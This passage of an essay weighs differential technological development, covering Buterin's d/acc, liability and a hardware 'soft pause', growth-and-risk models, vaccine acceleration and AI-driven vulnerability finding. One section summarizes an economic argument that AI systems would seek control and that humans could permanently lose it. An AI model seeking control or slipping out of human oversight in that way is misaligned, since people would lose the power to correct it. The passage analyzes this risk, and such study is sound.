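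This is his main disagreement with Bostrom, who listed surveillance among the technologies to hurry because it would make rules easier to enforce. Buterin would count a technology that gives a government that much power as a threat. In nine polls, he asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather see AI delayed by a decade for everyone or controlled by a single organization with a decade's head start. A majority chose the delay every time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, sympathizes but notes that followers of the founder of a decentralized currency system would be expected to answer that way.

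Buterin rejects a broad slowdown because technology and growth have done people so much good that any delay would deprive them of a lot, and because whoever cheats most will get ahead unless a government controls everything. He grants that restraint can work for a time, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons, but he does not expect it to work forever.

### Liability and a soft pause

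Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that the defenses he wanted might not be built in time. His program might work if strong AI were half a century away, but some AI safety researchers expected AI as capable as people within about three years and superintelligence about three years after that. They concluded that somebody also had to slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals on this point, and in 2025 he proposed two backup measures.

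He would start with legal liability, because it does not depend on guesses about how people will build AI. He cites a California bill as a warning against such guesses. The bill applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. Under his proposal, people harmed by an AI system could sue its users and the companies that developed it or offered it as a service, since many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He would also consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. A laboratory that left its DNA-printing machine open to hackers could then owe damages, so it would have a reason to buy better security.

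Nobody can sue after human extinction, so liability would have to reduce that risk by making companies careful about smaller accidents with similar causes. Buterin also concedes that liability does little to restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would support a "soft pause" on hardware. The aim would be to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would stop working unless it received digital signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. At least one of the three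 bodies would have no military ties.

This proposal is surprising from somebody who distrusts central power, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. Buterin accepts it partly because the scheme would do developers little harm until somebody used it. He also thinks people would use the pause well, and that a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. The exposure-window example leaves out this possible gain in productivity.

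He calls both measures stopgaps. A task that requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, and the hardware controls would no longer prevent it. The defenses would have to be ready by then, because a hostile AI might break into computers, release a plague or manipulate people.

### Who would pay

One of Nielsen's criticisms of d/acc is that markets tend to provide too little defense. They do provide plenty of safety when customers can see a danger and bear it themselves. For example, the de Havilland Comet was the world's first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, and the design never really recovered. Rival manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft.

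Refrigerators show both how the market can make a technology safer and where it fails to. Early ones used ammonia, which endangered the household, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons. Those were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer, which no individual customer had any reason to pay to protect. With most of the dangers d/acc is meant to address, too, a person who pays for protection gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Nielsen's example is Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit, presumably because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic. In his view, Buterin's first essay never explained how to change the market.

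Buterin's later proposals partly address this, since liability would create paying customers for security. In 2024 the startup program Entrepreneur First also began recruiting founders for defensive companies. It paid their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000, so at least one investor expected some defenses to make money.

Buterin proposes a method called deep funding for open-source work that nobody can sell. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to some result and by how much. Competing AI models then estimate the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the organizers combine the models that best match the jurors' answers. The method could divide a budget sensibly, but somebody still has to supply the money. A vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet has no ordinary customers, so it will probably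 depend on governments and philanthropists for some time.

### Whether the program depends on goodwill

A related objection is that d/acc relies on builders to remain well-intentioned. Buterin tells engineers to build profitable things but choose them with more care, which Nielsen calls largely an argument from values. Even if it persuades today's engineers, their successors will face their own temptations, and a norm that costs people money may not last for generations.

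Sandberg offers a partial reply in his discussion of the unilateralist's curse. If any one of many people can take a risky step, somebody will probably take it by mistake, even if they all mean well. The same logic helps useful defenses, because one willing funder may be enough. If ten funders each have an independent 20 percent chance of backing a good vaccine project, the chance that at least one backs it is about 89 percent. Restraint is much more fragile because everyone has to hold back. If ten laboratories each have an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding a dangerous experiment, the chance that they all avoid it is only about 35 percent.

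This is a good reason to think that defenses need less goodwill than bans do. But a vaccine that one funder develops still needs many people to manufacture and distribute it. And because one funder can be enough to develop a defense, one mistaken funder can also pay for a supposed defense that mainly helps attackers. The best protection against fading goodwill is to make the safer choice the profitable one. Solar power is approaching that point, and liability rules could do something similar for computer security.

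Nielsen's main concern about d/acc is that none of this helps against a danger that has no defense. His "recipes for ruin" are technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, no amount of spending on defense closes the exposure window. He thinks the only sensible way to govern such a recipe is to avoid discovering it, which puts him close to Joy's relinquishment, at least for that kind of knowledge.

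## The case for faster progress overall

Many people who want to speed up all of science and technology care mainly about prosperity, but a few economists have reached a similar conclusion from concern for human survival alone. They argue that faster growth can lower the total risk of catastrophe even if it raises that risk over the next few decades. A faster-growing society leaves each dangerous stage of technology sooner, and it becomes willing to pay more for safety as it gets richer.

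### Why richer societies pay more for safety

The idea about wealth comes largely from *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016), which examines how the theory of economic growth changes when some inventions save lives and others threaten them. If each new idea carries a tiny chance of killing a great many people, a poor society may still have good reason to keep inventing, since extra consumption may mean food or heating. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and loses more if its people die, because each year of their lives is more comfortable.

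Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) to someone who already consumes C units. The exponent γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 2 and that life is only just worth living at a consumption of 1. A year of life then has a utility of 1 − 1/C, and a person would value it at C² − C units of consumption. That is 2 units, or one year's consumption, for someone who consumes 2 units a year, and 56 units, or seven years' consumption, for someone who consumes 8.

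Jones concluded that society may come to value safety over growth in consumption. The best growth rate may then be well below what is feasible, and in some cases it is zero. However, as Clancy points out in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, growth does no harm in itself in the fuller version of Jones's model. Growth and safety draw on the same pool of inventors, and a society moves more of them to safety work as it gets richer.

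In a 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner used the same mechanism to argue for acceleration. In his model, a larger economy creates more risk each year, but faster growth also means people can afford to spend heavily on safety sooner. Faster growth can therefore raise the yearly risk and still lower the total risk.

### Spending less time in danger

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model that leaves out wealth and policy. In this model, A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, and δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all of time, and the chance that civilization never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X). An annual hazard rate of 1 percent adds as much to X in one year as a rate of 0.1 percent adds in ten years.

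If technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level once, so X can also be added up level by level:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Dividing by Ȧ accounts for the time spent at each level. If technology advances twice as fast throughout, civilization spends half as long at every level, and X halves.

This applies only to state risk. In the invented example below, civilization passes through three levels of technology and is then safe. Each of the two steps between levels adds 0.05 to cumulative risk, however long it takes.

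| Source of risk | Hazard per year | Years at present pace | Added to X | Years at double pace | Added to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early level | 0.1% | 40 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Dangerous level | 0.4% | 50 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Late level | 0.1% | 60 | 0.06 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Two steps between levels | – | – | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| Total | | 150 | 0.40 | 75 | 0.25 |

Doubling the pace halves state risk from 0.30 to 0.15 and leaves step risk at 0.10, so the chance of catastrophe falls from about 33 percent to 22 percent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same accounting for AI, where slowing down adds months of state risk without removing any step risk.

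The gain takes time to appear because the faster history reaches the dangerous level twenty years sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the reverse case, a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly hazard might fall at first, but people would then have to repeat the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization.

So far, the model gives no reason why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that anyone who speeds up progress because of this argument alone does so in the "blind hope" that the danger eventually declines.

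### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Their reason for expecting a decline is a version of Jones's point about wealth. Economists call a pattern a Kuznets curve if something first rises and then falls as a society gets richer, as some kinds of pollution do. To show how existential risk could follow such a curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this hazard function:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

A is again the level of technology, which now also sets the most that people could consume. The policy choice x, between 0 and 1, is the share of this maximum that they do consume, so consumption is C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but risky process. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. The exponent α determines how steeply the hazard rises with technology, so if α is 1, doubling A doubles the hazard. The exponent β determines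 how strongly sacrifice lowers the hazard, and if β is 2, halving x cuts it to a quarter.

A planner chooses x at each date to maximize people's expected utility. Raising x by 1 percent raises consumption by 1 percent, which brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by about β percent, at a cost proportional to βδv, where v is the value of civilization's future. In a poor society the benefit exceeds the cost even when x is 1, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Eventually the cost catches up with the benefit, and from then on the planner keeps them equal:

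C^(1−γ) = βδv, which gives δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv).

If γ is greater than 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows while v keeps rising toward a limit, so the hazard falls toward zero. When γ is 1.5, quadrupling consumption at least halves the hazard. If γ is less than 1, v eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard levels off above zero and catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think values above 1 better fit the evidence on how people value consumption.

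Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this model with γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2 and technology growing by 2 percent a year. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about another 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology skips ten years of hazard and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the timing of the peak partly to make the illustration clear, so these figures are not forecasts.

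The planner does not need to care much about distant generations, since it still brings the hazard down in the simulation while discounting the future by 2 percent a year. The planner also spends more on safety now when it expects faster growth later, because there is more to lose.

But the same settings imply that the decline is slow and expensive. In the long run, the hazard falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year while technology grows by 2 percent, and the difference goes to safety. After a century at those rates, people would be consuming only about 30 percent of what they could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They think this greatly understates the real sacrifice because it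 leaves out, among other things, the income that people forgo because of regulation. The small figure is consistent with their model, in which the planner spends nothing before the hazard peaks, but governments would eventually have to go far beyond it to match the planner.

Growth also has to stay fast enough. With these settings, if technology grew by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the hazard would fall so slowly that catastrophe would be certain.

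### When speed itself adds risk

The table assumes that going faster does not make each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption by letting the yearly step hazard rise with Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the pace of progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time it lasts, so total step risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard and halves the time it lasts, so total step risk doubles.

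Faster growth then lowers state risk but raises step risk. The growth rate with the lowest total risk may then be finite, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the newer version of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. In that version's abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that this rate "may easily be high."

A positive rate can still be slower than the present one. Take the state risk of 0.30 and step risk of 0.10 from the table, and let ζ be 2. If *m* is the pace as a multiple of today's, then

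X = 0.30/m + 0.10m.

The total risk is lowest at about 1.7 times the present pace and returns to 0.40 at three times the present pace. If step risk is instead 0.30 and state risk 0.10, the best pace is only about 0.6 times the present one. The case for accelerating therefore depends on how much of the danger is step risk. People who expect most of the danger to come from creating superintelligence have reason to think that share is large.

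Good safety policy can offset some of the extra step risk. In the model with a planner, acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula understates the cost of safety when many experiments run at once, because it assumes a single sacrifice protects against all of them. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are running, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

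### When safety does not keep up

The result also assumes that safety keeps pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample, a mathematical version of the institutional-lag argument, in which safety improves only with time. Suppose better laws and institutions multiply the hazard by 1/(1 + t)², where *t* is the number of years from now, whatever scientists do. If the danger from technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If acceleration makes the danger grow like (1 + t)^1.5 instead, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

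Their result on the benefits of acceleration applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up evenly. They agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research would. The model therefore gives much clearer support for choosing general acceleration over a general slowdown than for choosing it over selective acceleration.

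Governments may also fail to spend more on safety as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy on existential risk is far from the best available. Competition can produce such a failure even among people who understand the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Firms in the model expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a certain size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose on balance. A larger market can therefore make competitors more reckless, the opposite of the response Jones described.

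The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, which treats consumption as the source of danger. According to a summary of his argument, the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology instead, so the draft gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this objection, and it does make the danger depend directly on technology. But they still have to assume that spending can overcome the danger.

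They build that assumption into the condition that β is greater than α. Because x equals C/A, the hazard function can also be written as

δ = δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β.

If β is greater than α, people can lower the hazard by holding their consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Otherwise, they could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would amount to destroying civilization anyway. Nielsen's recipes for ruin, which anyone could make and nobody could defend against, would put the world in this second situation once people discovered them.

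If catastrophe is certain in the long run, speeding up cannot make it more likely, but it can make it come sooner. A civilization that stagnates with a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe each year can expect to last 10,000 years. If it instead advances quickly to a permanent risk of 1 percent a year, it can expect to last about a century after reaching that level. Neither civilization has any chance of surviving forever, but most people would prefer to live in the stagnant one.

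### How AI could break the safety response

Even if governments respond well to wealth, people have to stay in charge long enough to use what they have gained. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) doubt that people would stay in charge after the arrival of transformative AI, which the paper defines as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. The term p(doom) is common shorthand for the probability that AI leads to human extinction.

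Growiec and Prettner expect people to hand over control partly for economic reasons. A company that lets AI make its decisions can cut costs, and its rivals may have to do the same to survive. Slow human decisions would also hold back growth across the whole economy, so the people who most want growth would have an incentive to take humans out of the decisions. Growiec and Prettner also expect AI systems to seek control, because control helps with almost any goal. They think the loss of control would be permanent, since AI would keep improving much faster than people could.

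In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, people would no longer choose x. They might lose the power to get more safety just as they became rich enough to want far more of it. Pollution fell because people who had breathed dirty air could still pass laws against it. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers must get the goals of a transformative AI right before it takes control, with no room for trial and error.

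The speed of an AI boom would make it harder for legislatures to respond to greater wealth in time. Growiec and Prettner think output growth could rise toward 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, the economy would grow as much in about nine years as it would in a century at 2 percent. A legislature that took twenty years to respond would be far too late.

They also calculate what a planner would pay to avoid extinction from AI, and find that even a small risk justifies large spending on safety research. If the risk cannot be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to build transformative AI at all. This conclusion changes only if utility can grow without limit as people get richer. The Kuznets curve falls only if γ is greater than 1, and utility then has a limit. In the earlier example with γ at 2, utility cannot exceed 1, and someone consuming 8 units already has 0.875. If the alternative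 is to stay at 8 units, unlimited wealth is worth at most a 12.5 percent chance of death. The preferences that make a rich society careful therefore also make it less willing to risk extinction to get richer.

Growiec and Prettner rely mostly on economic incentives and theories about how AI systems will behave to argue that AI could take over, so readers who expect people to keep control will find the Kuznets curve more reassuring. But their argument matters even if a takeover is unlikely, because later wealth cannot reduce a small chance of permanently losing control.

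### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a political position that spread online from 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. They tend to trust markets over regulators, and some describe growth as the natural direction of life and civilization. They do not base their case on models of cumulative risk.

Many of them also think the danger from AI is small. In July 2026, Semafor reported that AI accelerationists had criticized a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the United States and China to temporarily pause frontier AI research. The accelerationists dismissed the "doomer" idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. People outside the movement also defend acceleration for its benefits. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) emphasizes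 faster medical progress and greater prosperity for the billions of people alive today.

Advocates of growth have nonetheless taken up Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, explains their model and ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make no such claim, and they warn that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. They note that one could read Andreessen's manifesto as a claim that people should never give up much consumption for safety. If people gave up none in their model, the hazard would keep rising with technology and catastrophe would be certain.

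## Whether defenses can be identified and deliberately sped up

Selective acceleration assumes that someone can identify defensive work and speed it up without speeding up the danger just as much. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), von Neumann remarked that nobody can separate the lions from the lambs, and explained why he thought bans would fail. He had worked on the first atomic bombs, and when the essay appeared he sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, which guarded American nuclear secrets.

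One of von Neumann's examples was control of the climate, which he expected within a few decades. Anyone who learned to weaken a hurricane would also learn much of what they needed to use weather as a weapon. He thought any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects would break down within a decade, and that military secrecy lasted perhaps half as long. Banning the harmful subjects would not solve the problem, because they have military uses and whoever broke the ban would gain an advantage. The ban would have to be enforced worldwide, and he thought an authority capable of that could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary.

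John von Neumann's argument in the essay is mainly against prohibition, though *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, a post sharing it on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets it to mean that differential technological development is doomed. He wrote that a separation of useful from harmful techniques would have to endure, whereas with military secrecy even a few years can matter. A few years can also matter to people who want a defense to arrive first. If a vaccine takes three years to develop and distribute, a five-year delay in the weapon is long enough, even if anyone can make the weapon afterwards.

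Five years to prepare helps less if nobody knows what to prepare for, or if the defense requires replacing equipment that lasts for decades. It may not help at all if the defensive research reveals how to make the weapon. Critics fear this about gain-of-function research, in which biologists give viruses new abilities in order to study them.

### When both sides get better tools

Even if nobody can separate attack from defense, the two sides may not benefit equally when both improve. In the two main examples in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

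Their first example is a ground invasion. A small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader can gather its troops at a weak point and break through. As both armies grow, the breakthroughs get larger at first, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line. By an old rule of thumb, the invader needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, and only so many troops can usefully crowd into one place.

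The second example is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then expect to be left with

S = A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, where (N − D)/N is the share that the defender missed.

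Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it. If the defender fixes only a fraction *f* of what it finds, D in the formula becomes *f*D. For a program with 100 flaws, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 25.5 |
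| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better tools help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. But if the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, or fewer, better tools help the attacker however good they get.

The formula also gives the value of a head start, assuming again that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side can find 10 of the 100 flaws, doubling only the defender's effort cuts the attacker's usable flaws from 9 to 8. If each side can find 50, doubling the defender's effort cuts them from 25 to zero. Giving defenders a better tool first should therefore matter most when the tool can find a large share of the flaws.

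Garfinkel and Dafoe mention two complications. Programmers keep introducing new flaws, so defenders have to find old ones faster than new ones appear. But automated tools may tend to find the same flaws whoever runs them, which would help defenders because attackers would find fewer flaws that defenders had missed.

The pattern also depends on whether a defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, about 3 missiles get through in an attack of 10 and about 30 in an attack of 100. More spending on both sides therefore means more destruction, which is consistent with Joy's pessimism about missile shields. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, so their results do not settle whether more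 investment in biology would favor attackers or defenders.

Some people doubt that the balance will shift very far. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares fears of a massive shift toward offense to failed predictions that the world would collapse as oil ran out. Others are reassured that deaths in war show no obvious long-term trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure how easy it is to attack. For example, nobody has a reliable defense against a large nuclear strike, yet such a strike has never killed anyone, perhaps because the countries able to launch one deter each other.

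### Vaccines against COVID-19

Governments have shown they can speed up at least one important defense. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Within days, researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had designed a vaccine. They could work so fast because scientists studying related coronaviruses had already learned how to hold the surface protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the following eleven months.

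In May 2020, the United States government announced Operation Warp Speed to shorten those stages. A company normally waits until it knows a vaccine works before making large quantities, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running. As a hypothetical example, if trials took eight months and setting up production took six, doing one after the other would take fourteen months, while doing both at once would take eight. This would save six months, but the doses would be worthless if the vaccine failed.

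The program also ordered vaccines in advance. In July 2020, it agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the vaccine that Pfizer was developing with the German company BioNTech, if regulators authorized it. Pfizer took no development money from the program, but the order guaranteed it a customer. American regulators authorized its vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later. Before then, the fastest vaccine to be developed was the one against mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s.

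Warp Speed's managers backed several vaccine candidates built on three different technologies, so they did not have to guess which one would succeed. They accepted that some of the money would be wasted. They promised up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's vaccine, which American regulators never authorized, and $1.6 billion for Novavax's, which regulators authorized only in July 2022. A funder who wants to speed up a defense this way has to choose the right problem but can use trials to find out which solution works.

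The number of lives the vaccines saved is much harder to estimate. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories and compared it with a simulated year without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which include those that countries failed to record as COVID-19.

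Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* that vaccination averted only about 2.5 million deaths in those years (range 1.4 to 4 million). They placed 57 percent of the averted deaths in the Omicron period, which began around the end of 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied, so the two estimates for that year differ by a factor of at least 13.

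Much of the gap comes from assumptions about a world without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people in that world would have relaxed their precautions much as they actually did. If people had stayed more careful, fewer would have died without vaccines, which would mean that the vaccines saved fewer lives. Ioannidis and colleagues combined estimates of how many people caught the virus, how often it killed people of each age, and how well the vaccines prevented death. They assumed that infection was less deadly than Watson and colleagues did, and their method focuses on people whom a vaccine protected directly.

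Neither figure measures what Warp Speed achieved, because much of the world received vaccines developed in China or Britain, and companies would have produced some vaccine without the program. Still, the deaths averted in the first year are a rough guide to how many more people would have died if vaccines had arrived a year later, and even the lower estimate is about a million.

The program did less well at getting people vaccinated. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020. By December 30, they had distributed about 12 million doses, and fewer than 3 million people had received one. People in poor countries waited far longer. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination would have averted nearly 600,000 more deaths if every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021.

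Political support for a defense can also disappear. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. In August 2025, the US health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

### Software flaws in 2026

Project Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start with a tool that attackers would also want. The AI company Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, offering selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It reports the flaws it finds to the software's maintainers, who often work without pay.

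Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. On November 2, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the original project | 629 |

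Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 vulnerability reports without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company said its main constraint was how many findings people could check. The models had become much better at finding flaws, but the number of people available to deal with them had not grown to match.

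Critics describe the results more harshly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded only 15 of those fixes since early September, while its models found nearly 12,000 new candidate flaws.

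*Glasswing*, a German analysis (Cornelißen, 2026), explains that Anthropic's own figure of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The higher number is probably the better measure of progress, but it is still only about 12 percent of the flaws reported. Since late May, when Anthropic had counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, the share fixed has doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a fix has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

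In the example with 100 flaws, better tools could start to favor the defender only if it fixed more than half of the flaws it found. The share fixed in open-source software is far below that for now, although many reports are so recent that maintainers have had little time to act. The public figures also omit any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have fixed in their own products.

Sending more reports does not necessarily lead to more fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and analyzed 34 of them. He concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as minor. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that 80 percent of its 120 findings now have fixes. Maintainers seem more willing to act on a report that somebody has already checked, but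 checking takes human time, which is scarce.

VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding sits unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to discover it. Anthropic's ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, and if other defenders can rediscover a flaw, attackers presumably can too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find favors the defender, but only because the model assumes that attackers can no longer use a flaw once the defender has found it.

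Attackers ignore most flaws, but the total has grown fast. VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by November 9, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Even if attackers exploit only a small share, a higher total gives them more openings. If the share were 1.4 percent in both years, to take an illustrative figure, they would have exploited about 1,300 flaws so far in 2026, compared with about 670 in all of 2025.

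VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the flaws published in 2026 and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. At the assumed rate of 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about six. VulnCheck treats the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Defenders could also have fixed the flaws in time, which is the purpose of Glasswing, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

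A company like Microsoft is better placed than many open-source maintainers to fix software flaws once they are discovered. It owns the code, pays the people who repair it, and sends monthly updates directly to its customers' computers. Many open-source maintainers have no comparable staff, and their software may be part of other companies' products that they have never heard of.

Fixing a flaw sometimes means changing only a few lines of code, but the fix may take a long time to reach users. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the security researcher Roi Nisimi discusses fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from a released version. People who use that version are still exposed, and may even be worse off than before, because an attacker can study the public fix to find the flaw. Anthropic likewise warns that a released patch may not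 be widely installed. Some companies now work on these later stages. Red Hat's Lightwell project, for example, has remediated 400 open-source flaws, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

A funder who pays only for finding flaws may therefore speed up the wrong stage, because attackers can use that work too. Paying maintainers to check reports, write repairs and distribute them mostly helps defenders.

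### Removing hacking skills from an AI model

Von Neumann's claim that nobody can separate useful from harmful techniques was recently tested fairly directly. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an AI model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it planned to publish for anyone to download. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had first removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. When Moonshot then tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts.

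Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the earlier Kimi K3 had failed 66.7 percent. Most of the improvement in hacking seems to come from a general improvement in writing and understanding code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading American model.

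The result supports von Neumann's view that the skills are hard to separate, but it doesn't make trying to separate them pointless. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing a model that would extend what freely available models can do in hacking. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The released version of K3.1 Pro scored below that, while the version without the cuts would have had the highest score of the open models in Moonshot's comparison.

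A more thorough removal might also have hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models improve security because more organizations can use them to check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Finding a flaw in one's own program takes much the same skill as finding one in someone else's. This overlap also complicates export rules. InternetUA reports that China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically, which defenders also use.

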